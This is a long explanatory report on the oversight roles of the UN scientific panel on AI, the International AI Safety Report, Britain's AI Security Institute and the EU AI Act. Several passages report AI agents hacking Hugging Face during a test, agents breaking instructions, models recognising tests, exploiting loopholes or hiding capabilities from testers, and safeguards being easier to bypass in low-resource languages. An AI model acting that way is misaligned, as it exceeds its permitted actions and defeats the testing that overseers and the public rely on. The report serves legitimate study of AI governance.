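# Formal roles for scientific and intergovernmental bodies in overseeing advanced AI

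## What a formal oversight role is, and which bodies have one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that developers build on them. A few companies train these models. Since 2023, governments have set up several kinds of body to monitor this work: panels of scientists who report on the evidence, public institutes that test models and, in the European Union, a regulator. Politicians, scholars and some of the companies have proposed others, including an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Most of the existing bodies cannot compel a company to do anything, though the EU regulator can demand a company's source code.

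A body has a formal role when a treaty, resolution, statute or contract gives it a function and states what follows when it acts. The strength of that role depends on where the body's authority comes from, what it may demand and from whom, and what happens after it acts, especially if a developer refuses to comply.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 experts who serve three-year terms. Its authority comes from resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. The Panel must give governments one "non-prescriptive" summary report a year, covering only non-military AI. The resolution requires candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest but places no duty on developers. The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance,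 a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, who are not required to do anything in response.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does far more intrusive work, testing leading models before their release. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill. All three questions have fuller answers in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 90, a panel of independent experts may send the European Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then evaluate the model under Article 92, and it can fine a company that denies it access.

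### The functions, from weakest to strongest

Oversight divides into eight functions. The order below follows how far each one reaches into a developer's business.

1. Advise. A body recommends a course of action, and governments or companies are free to ignore it.
2. Assess. Experts gather and weigh the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. The usual precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).
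3. Evaluate. Testers examine a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how well its protections hold. From this point on, the body needs something that only the developer can give, namely access.
4. Raise an alert. A body formally warns an authority, or all governments, of a particular danger. One scheme in the literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), *International AI Institutions*, borrows Interpol's "red notice" and adds an arbitration board before which a developer could contest the warning.
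5. Certify. A body finds that a state, a developer or a model meets an agreed standard. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point to civil aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without international certification.
6. Inspect. Inspectors check on the spot, in data centres for instance, that a state or developer is doing what it promised. Monitoring has milder forms too: states can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or an organisation can check whether national regulators do their job.
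7. License. Training or releasing a model becomes unlawful without prior permission. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international agency to approve every deployment, and every training run above a certain size.
8. Sanction. An authority fines a company, orders a model off the market or bars the company from trading.

A body's actual influence can differ from this order. Developers can easily do without a certificate that isn't required in any market, whereas an alert that forced a regulator to act within days might delay a release. The drafters of the mandate determine how much influence the body has by specifying what must happen after it acts, or by leaving that unspecified.

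### Why a neutral body

One argument for neutral oversight is that the risks cross borders. People can use an AI product from abroad, and an accident or misuse in one country can cause damage in another. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it. They were considering models that could reinvent dangerous chemicals or help write cyberweapons. This is a good argument for common standards but a weaker one for a new organisation. Maas and Villalobos list other routes to such standards, including strict rules in one large market that spill over to companies elsewhere, known to lawyers as the "Brussels Effect".

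Developers should not be the only judges of their own models, because a company that finds its model unsafe has to pay for the delay. For example, between May and July 2026, AI agents hacked the online platform Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had started, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because their makers had to answer for them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). None of this requires an international body, since a national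 institute or regulator could judge the models if it had access that did not depend on the company's goodwill.

A national oversight body cannot address rivalry between states. Opponents of regulation already argue that it will make their country lose its lead, and Ho and colleagues expect that pressure to grow as AI advances. Two rival governments might both prefer more testing or a slower pace, but each would need to know that the other was keeping to the agreement, and neither is likely to take the other's word for it. An inspector who belongs to neither side could provide that assurance. Ho and colleagues caution that states may fear inspections will expose their secrets, and that negotiators have often failed to agree on verification, as they did for biological weapons.

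### From 2023 to December 2026

Scholars had outlined international AI agencies for years before the idea reached a wide public in May 2023. That month, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about AI systems far more capable than any that then existed. They expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. This authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the processing power used for training). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of this first, and individual countries could follow. The three did not want licences or audits for projects below the threshold.

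Guterres soon backed the idea. But governments began at the other end of the scale, with assessment and testing. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries commissioned an expert review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain also founded its testing institute that month. Ten other countries have since set up similar organisations, and public testing institutes now cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

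The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and the UN General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025. Guterres proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States objected to how he chose them, and the Inquirer quoted its representative as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" if authoritarian regimes might influence those bodies. The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the members described a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern AI but may find it too late to act once the evidence is clear.

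The European Commission's power to evaluate models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Pressure for something similar at world level grew that autumn. In September the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and asked governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning an agreed level of ability or risk. The signatories on publication included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore,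 but not the United States or China.

President Trump took a different approach that month. He gathered a number of leading executives, who signed an agreement that *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation. By contrast, the British government proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill in October that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever in the world they are, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

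On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). An international authority with power over developers was still an idea for states to explore, three and a half years after the OpenAI proposal.

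### Two ways of classifying the proposals

Two classifications have become the usual guides to the many proposals of these years. Ho and colleagues list eight things international bodies might do for AI, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and group them into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to work on AI safety.

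Political interests could capture the Commission, and there was little settled science for it to summarise. The Governance Organization would have to write standards as fast as the technology changes and persuade states to join. The Collaborative might spread dangerous tools along with useful ones, and the Safety Project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

In a broader review, Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models by purpose. The table lists these models beside the institutions Ho and colleagues describe, using the review's classification of those institutions.

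| Model in Maas and Villalobos | Common precedents | Counterpart in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G7, G20, conferences of treaty members | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in its monitoring work |
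| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None |
| International joint research | CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

Joint laboratories of the kind that their advocates call a "CERN for AI" would develop AI rather than oversee it.

Maas and Villalobos's seven-part scheme separates the jobs of aligning national rules and catching those who break them, which Ho and colleagues give to a single organisation. It also covers emergencies. Both schemes sort institutions by purpose, which is a poor guide to how much power they have. For example, the "coordination" category in the seven-part scheme includes both bodies that only help governments harmonise their policies and a proposed body that could order companies to stop using a model.

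The institutions governments have built for AI form a regime complex, a set of overlapping arrangements with different members and tasks, in which no institution has authority over the rest. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, predicted this outcome and assessed it mostly favourably. Climate policy works in the same way, through treaties, the IPCC, development banks and smaller groups of states. A regime complex lets different groups of states work on several problems at once, and the work can begin before any state has ratified a treaty.

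The paper acknowledges the drawbacks of having nobody in charge. Bodies duplicate one another's work and leave gaps between them, and a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or found a rival. For oversight, the gaps matter most, because several bodies can report on a developer that is accountable to none of them.

The table below shows the powers of the main international, European and British bodies in early December 2026. The last row draws on Article 93 of the AI Act, which covers the measures the Commission may request, and Article 101, which sets the fines.

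| Body | Legal basis | What it may require of a developer | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Nothing | No consequence |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The same resolution | Nothing | No consequence |
| Safety Report | Commission from 28 countries at the 2023 summit; no treaty | Nothing | No consequence |
| Network of institutes | Cooperation between governments; no treaty | Nothing | No consequence |
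| UK AI Security Institute | Government institute without statutory power over models | Nothing; it asks for access | No legal penalty; the proposed powers of October 2026 are not yet law |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act, Articles 68 and 90 | Nothing itself; it may send the Commission a qualified alert | The Commission may take up the case |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | Information; access to the model, including source code; measures to reduce a risk; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | A fine of up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

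## How scientific panels assess AI for governments

A scientific assessment is a review of existing research that experts carry out at the request of governments. The experts judge how far to trust that research and report what researchers agree on, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet. Once governments have given the mandate and the scope is set, authors gather evidence and write drafts, outsiders review them, governments comment or approve, and the finished text goes to whoever asked for it. How much weight the assessment carries depends a good deal on who controls each step.

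### The climate panel as a model

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member governments and has completed six rounds of assessment. A round starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline of each report. Member governments then approve the outline, so they agree on the questions before the writing begins. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees.

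The authors assess research published by a cut-off date and express their confidence in fixed terms, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must respond to every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and responses. For the 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications and responded to 78,007 comments.

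Government delegates then review each report's Summary for Policymakers, which most officials read instead of the full text. They go through it line by line, often for a week or more, until none of them objects to any sentence. Few other scientific bodies have this step. The scientists who wrote the report attend and can veto wording that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

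The veto protects the summary's accuracy, but it cannot stop governments from removing true statements. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures that sorted countries' emissions by income group, though these remained in the full report. Scientists accept such removals because governments cannot easily disown a text that their own delegates agreed to. The procedure is also slow. Governments approved the outline of the 2021 volume in September 2017, almost four years before it appeared.

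### The UN Panel

The UN Panel's mandate takes its language from the IPCC but omits most of the IPCC's procedure. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The members choose their own working groups, may consult outside experts informally, and may add thematic briefs to the annual report when they think it necessary. The mandate excludes military matters, and the members concluded that this exclusion also covers the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, to the extent that this use concerns the military domain.

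Governments have a much smaller role in the UN Panel's work than in climate assessments. Under the rules in the Panel's *FAQ*, its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs report on the Panel's work to the General Assembly and hear delegates' views. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, opened one such briefing on 19 June 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026).

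The UN Panel's members could work fast because they had no approval session. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, they first met on 3 March, and they released their preliminary report on 1 July. In between, they held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The faster schedule meant less review before publication. The IPCC sends out two drafts for comment before it publishes, whereas the UN Panel plans to consult outside experts more widely afterwards. The report has the members' "broad" agreement, but none of them has to endorse every point.

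It covers seven domains.

| Domain | Main finding |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | AI is moving from recognising patterns to acting on its own, and evaluation methods are not keeping up |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for one task bring measurable gains where infrastructure, local adaptation and trained people are in place |
| Economy | Productivity gains require investment in skills, data and reorganisation; who will capture them is unresolved |
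| Security, systems and environment | AI agents widen the range of possible attacks on critical infrastructure, and development is outrunning efforts to reduce the risks |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Governments need to look at how companies design persuasive systems, beyond the individual outputs |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves most of the world's languages badly, and people use chatbots for mental health advice well ahead of the safety evidence |
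| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, and few of them measure real-world effects |

All seven include the finding that matters most for oversight, that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence of agents already breaking them. They said they could not yet draw confident conclusions on some subjects, including AI's effect on jobs, how much it helps non-state groups make biological weapons, and whether existing governance instruments work at all.

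Deciding the scope of such a report involves political choices even when no government takes part. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the Panel's definition of AI, which describes machine systems that perceive, learn and act but does not mention the people who develop and train them. He fears that policies based on the report will also overlook these people. His objection is fair to the definition but less fair to the whole report, in which the Panel's members also wrote that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms".

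The Panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first full session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and produces a summary by its two co-chairs, but no decisions. The co-chairs of the next session, which the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* page dates to May 2027 in New York, must also consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states promised to create the Panel. Under the resolution, the co-chairs must take account of earlier Dialogue summaries and contributions from other stakeholders. The resolution does not specifically mention the Panel's reports, so the Panel's findings may reach negotiators only through someone else's summary.

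Since July the Panel has issued two thematic briefs. The first, on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, came out on 21 September as an advance unedited version, according to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The second, published in the days before the Barbados summit of 23 November, covers what countries need to benefit from AI. Countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The Panel's members found that investment is scarcest in data and its governance, the layer that countries can reuse most.

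The November brief reports that in some languages with little training data, users can get around a model's safety protections more easily than in English, according to a summary in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. A government that relies on tests run in English may therefore overestimate how safe a model is for its own population. As a remedy, the brief suggests that countries develop test sets with native speakers, which does not require a frontier laboratory. The members also argued that countries can avoid many risks by choosing narrower tools. That is plausible for harms from a country's own use of AI, but much less so for a cyberattack launched from abroad with a frontier model.

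### The Safety Report

The Safety Report is older than the UN Panel and has a looser mandate. The governments that commissioned it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit created no permanent organisation to write it. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, share the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. Each came out shortly before an international AI summit, which gave it an audience of ministers.

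More than 30 people write the report, and specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominating bodies includes China, India, the EU and the UN, but not the United States. The nominees give only technical feedback, which the writers adopt "where appropriate", so a government can have its nominee argue against a sentence but cannot remove it.

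The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as the loss of human control and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly because the UN Panel would cover such matters. It added scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute, to give policymakers a range of possible futures.

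They found that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

The two bodies overlap more than their mandates suggest. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. The Panel's members also cite the Safety Report for several of their central points, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. When both bodies reach the same conclusion, it therefore does not count as confirmation by two independent teams.

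### Would line-by-line approval help?

Neither AI body asks governments to agree to its text. The Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, and the UN Panel's report has a similar disclaimer for the United Nations and its member states. A minister can therefore praise either report publicly and disregard it in domestic policy without contradicting anything the ministry has signed.

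Scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, while governments want assessments that fit political realities. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance between the two fragile. He argues in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that institutions lose authority when they fail to keep that balance. He cites climate change and biodiversity as cases where a good balance has made collective action possible.

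The argument for copying the IPCC is that governments would find it hard to dismiss findings they had approved. A summary approved by both Washington and Beijing could also give negotiators an agreed starting point for rules on testing. But approval would take time, because it requires rounds of government review before the approval session. Consensus would also let a single government strike out a sentence about its own companies. While most climate findings concern emissions to which every country contributes, a finding about frontier AI may concern one company's model, which would give that company's home government a direct interest in the wording. The United States and China, whose approval would matter most, would also have the most to protect, since they hold 75% and 15% respectively of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the UN Panel's figures.

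As a compromise, governments could approve a short annual summary while the experts kept full control of urgent briefs. Governments already have tight control over the IPCC's summary and little over its chapters. But they would most want a say in briefs on ongoing incidents, and might not agree to give it up.

### Evidence that the panels cannot demand

The AI panels depend far more on the companies whose products they assess than climate scientists do on private companies. Climate scientists get much of their data from public weather stations, satellites and research ships. AI developers know things about their own systems that outsiders do not, and they design most of the methods for testing them. The UN Panel found that government experts receive mainly "the testing data that developers choose to share", apart from some legally required disclosures.

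Neither panel has a right to request documents, and neither tests models. If a developer keeps an alarming result to itself, the panels will not learn of it unless somebody leaks it or an outside researcher finds the same thing.

In the preliminary report, for example, the members describe how advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software in April 2026. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Their sources include an announcement by Anthropic, whose Mythos model they single out, and an article by engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. As an outside user, Mozilla could confirm part of the story from its own repairs. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. When a company keeps a model to itself or shares it with only a few partners, the panels may have only the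 company's account.

Even basic facts about AI use are hard to obtain. Panel members estimated that AI has more than a billion weekly users, but they had to rely on figures that individual companies publish, because no provider releases numbers that are comparable across platforms. They concluded that the economic and social effects of AI will remain difficult to measure unless developers give statisticians more access.

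The panels cannot recommend binding measures. The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. The UN Panel's mandate bars it from being prescriptive, though its members sometimes come close. They wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a platform at the UN would be "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, states and scientists. But they do not name a law that a parliament should pass or a threshold at which a developer should have to stop, and they do not ask any particular government to act.

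That restraint lets governments that disagree about regulation accept the same account of the evidence. Scientists who campaigned for a particular law would find it harder to appear neutral about the facts behind it. But the members also wrote that "current oversight mechanisms are unable to adequately manage" the risk of losing control of AI agents. Someone has to turn that finding into a duty that a company can meet or break, and no one at the international level has that job.

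### When clear evidence comes too late

The UN Panel took the idea of an "evidence dilemma", the problem that clear evidence may come too late to act on, from the Safety Report, which it cites. The Safety Report gives more attention to the opposite risk, that a government acting too early may entrench measures that do not work. When the Panel's preliminary report came out, Guterres told leaders that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urged them to act without delay, Xinhua reported.

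The UN Panel cites research that found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, a year after an annual report, agents will manage tasks three to eight times as long as those it describes. Over the four years that an IPCC volume takes, the length would increase more than a hundredfold, so an AI assessment on that timetable would describe systems that were no longer in use.

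Both bodies have responded by publishing more often. The Safety Report's team issued two short "Key Updates" between full editions, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and their implications for risk and another in November on technical safeguards and risk management. The UN Panel can issue thematic briefs between its annual reports. The value of these briefs was clear in the summer of 2026, when the preliminary report appeared while the Hugging Face incident was still unfolding. Without the power to issue a brief, the members would have had to wait ten months for the next annual report to address the incident.

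Shorter publications get evidence to ministers sooner, but they do not shorten the time between the appearance of a danger and the first good evidence of it, which may be the longer delay. When models score almost perfectly on a test, researchers have to build a new one. A model may also have memorised the answers, or may recognise the test and behave differently. The effects of AI on employment or on trust in elections take years to show in statistics.

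The UN Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its members describe three approaches that would produce evidence sooner: testing models in realistic, changing environments instead of with fixed questionnaires, examining what happens inside a model, and measuring continuously after release through usage data and incident reports. But realistic tests are expensive and few organisations have paid for them, some of the internal methods require deeper access to a company's model, and there is no common standard for analysing usage without invading privacy. The panels have neither a testing budget nor the authority to compel disclosure, so others with money or legal powers have to fill these gaps.

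Another response is for a government or developer to commit in advance to a measure that takes effect if a test shows a certain dangerous capability. This shortens the argument once the evidence arrives. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, singled out such "if-then" commitments in his foreword to the 2026 Safety Report. They answer the charge of acting too early, since nothing happens until the condition is met. But if a model can hide a capability from its testers, the measure may never take effect, and the Safety Report warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

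### What has followed from the reports

One IPCC report, for example, had a traceable effect on British law. When governments concluded the Paris Agreement in 2015, they invited the IPCC to report on the consequences of 1.5°C of warming. The report came out in October 2018. The British government then asked its Committee on Climate Change whether to tighten the national target, and Parliament made net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal duty in June 2019. Ministers needed the committee's advice before they could change the target, so there was an established process for the scientific finding to influence the law.

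No known law, technical standard or company decision can be clearly traced to the Safety Report or the UN Panel. The closest candidates have other explanations. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, as Bengio and colleagues record, but leading developers had already promised such documents at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. The Panel published its September brief for that audience, but most leaders would probably have spoken about AI anyway.

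The UN Panel began work only in February 2026, and influence of this kind often leaves no written trace, so the lack of a clear case of influence is only weak evidence that the reports have had no effect. No government or developer has a duty to reply to either AI report, whereas in Britain's climate policy a committee must give advice and ministers must obtain it. States could change this in 2027, when the General Assembly may decide, as part of its review of the Global Digital Compact, whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue and on what terms.

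## Whether the panels are independent and expert enough

Researchers usually judge science advice by three criteria, which grew out of studies of environmental policy in the early 2000s. Advice must be credible, meaning that other scientists trust its evidence and reasoning. It must be legitimate, meaning that the people it affects regard the process as fair and open to their views. It must also be relevant to an actual decision. Advice that fails badly on one of these criteria tends to have little influence, even if it does well on the other two.

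Changes that strengthen a panel in one respect often weaken it in another. Governments that help write a report are more likely to accept it as legitimate, but scientists may then suspect that politics shaped the findings. A brief that comes out within weeks of an incident helps ministers more than a thorough account two years later, though fewer people will have checked it. AI adds a further difficulty because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them, so a panel that appoints them gains expertise but gives everyone else a reason to doubt its fairness.

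### How the UN chose its 40 experts

Governments disagreed about how much say they should have in choosing the experts. Developing countries wanted a larger part in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Under the draft of the founding resolution circulated in June (United Nations, 2025), the Secretary-General would give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by states, and no more than two members could share a nationality. The July draft (United Nations, 2025) dropped both and kept only a limit of two members per affiliation. The UN General Assembly restored both provisions in August.

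People from more than 140 countries applied between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates before Guterres chose the members, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The panel has 19 women and 21 men. By the UN's regional groups, 15 members come from Western Europe and the countries grouped with it (such as Canada and Australia), ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Only the United States, China and Germany have two members each.

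Nationality is a rough measure of whose experience a panel contains. In the biographies on the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page, eight people hold posts at American universities, but only two of them count as American. The other six include the members from Iran, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Their careers reflect where the research jobs are, and they may know both places well. But a government that wanted to hear from its own institutions may instead be hearing from a compatriot who works at an American university such as Princeton.

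The General Assembly voted on the list as a whole in February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The list passed 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. About 70 of the 193 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member because of his links to a state-owned bank, presumably Sberbank, where he is a managing director. Delegates could not vote on individual names, so Ukraine could register that objection only by abstaining or by voting against all 40.

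A majority of that size gives the Panel a good claim to legitimacy in most of the world, but a weaker one in the country where most frontier developers are based. Britain's representative urged the new members to agree among themselves how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The resolution had left all this open, which Oweke attributes to expediency, since governments could not agree on anything more detailed. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, all member states meet to decide such rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

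### How the Safety Report chooses its writers

One person, the chair, makes most of these choices for the Safety Report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and makes the final decisions on scope and wording. Governments nominate only the advisory panel.

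| | UN Panel | Safety Report, 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General proposes them; the General Assembly appoints them | The chair appoints writers and senior advisers; governments nominate the advisory panel |
| Limits on membership | Two per nationality or affiliation; no UN employees | No numerical limits; the chair should draw on a range of backgrounds |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates and members must disclose their interests | Reports should be transparent about contributors' interests |
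| Final say on the text | The members, by broad consensus | The chair |
| Disagreement | A general notice that no member has to endorse every point | Advisers may have differing views noted in a footnote or an appendix |

A chair with the final say can settle disputes quickly, which helps when a report has to be ready for a summit. But it also makes the report's credibility depend heavily on one scientist's judgement and reputation. The Safety Report's rules on dissent are still better than the UN Panel's practice, because an adviser who loses an argument can put the objection on record.

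The two projects have more people in common than their chair. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) cites the 2025 Safety Report with its full list of contributors. Five of them now sit on the UN Panel: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. A sixth, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the Panel's secretariat. Some overlap is natural in a small field, but it makes the selection of each group matter more, because a bias in one could carry over to the other.

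### Interests and money

UN Panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests as candidates and throughout their service. As UN "experts on mission", they have also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Neither rule bars members from working for a developer. Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at large American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The European Union (2025) set a stricter standard for its own scientific panel, whose experts should be independent of any AI provider.

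Outsiders cannot check what members of the UN Panel have disclosed. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the preliminary report came without any declarations of individual interests. They compare the Panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declaration forms in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules on when a member must step aside. They do not regard the missing declarations as evidence that industry has captured the Panel. Nor are they hostile to the Panel itself, as Dignum served on the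 UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

The finances of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are also hard to follow. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions, which donors or the UN must make public. Its resolution sets no budget and does not mention pay. In the preliminary report, the Panel's secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. It does not give the amounts or any conditions.

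In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed. Such ties do not show that anyone altered a finding, but readers cannot find out whether a particular member should have stayed out of a particular chapter. Publishing the declarations of interest would be an easy remedy. Pooled funding, which Tucker and colleagues also recommend, would take longer to arrange but would prevent any one donor from paying for a specific piece of work.

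Governments also wanted to limit the influence of the UN's own offices. Oweke writes that agencies compete for mandates and donations and sometimes give self-serving advice. He says this is why member states were unwilling to let the UN's digital office run the secretariat and looked to a wider group of agencies. The digital office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The reporting lines offer some protection, because the three people who help with editing and drafting answer to the Panel on content and to the UN University on administration.

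A different structure could have dealt with several of these problems. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a small expert committee with no ties to industry or government. Up to three people with industry links could join each working group below it. In a fuller version, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the committee has 15 to 20 technical experts, and a council of 40 states sits above it. Governments would have had a visible role without writing the science. Company researchers could have contributed what they know, but they would not have controlled the conclusions. However, a third layer of people to appoint and consult would have made it difficult to produce a report in four months.

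### Expertise inside the companies

The UN Panel's members include a specialist in children's rights, a philosopher of technology, a physicist who measures space radiation and a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel needs that breadth because its mandate runs from agriculture to human rights, but the breadth also leaves fewer places for people who have built or tested frontier models. Maximilian Nickel, who leads research on the alignment and governance of frontier AI at Meta, is one of the few members whose biography mentions such models. No member's biography lists a post at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

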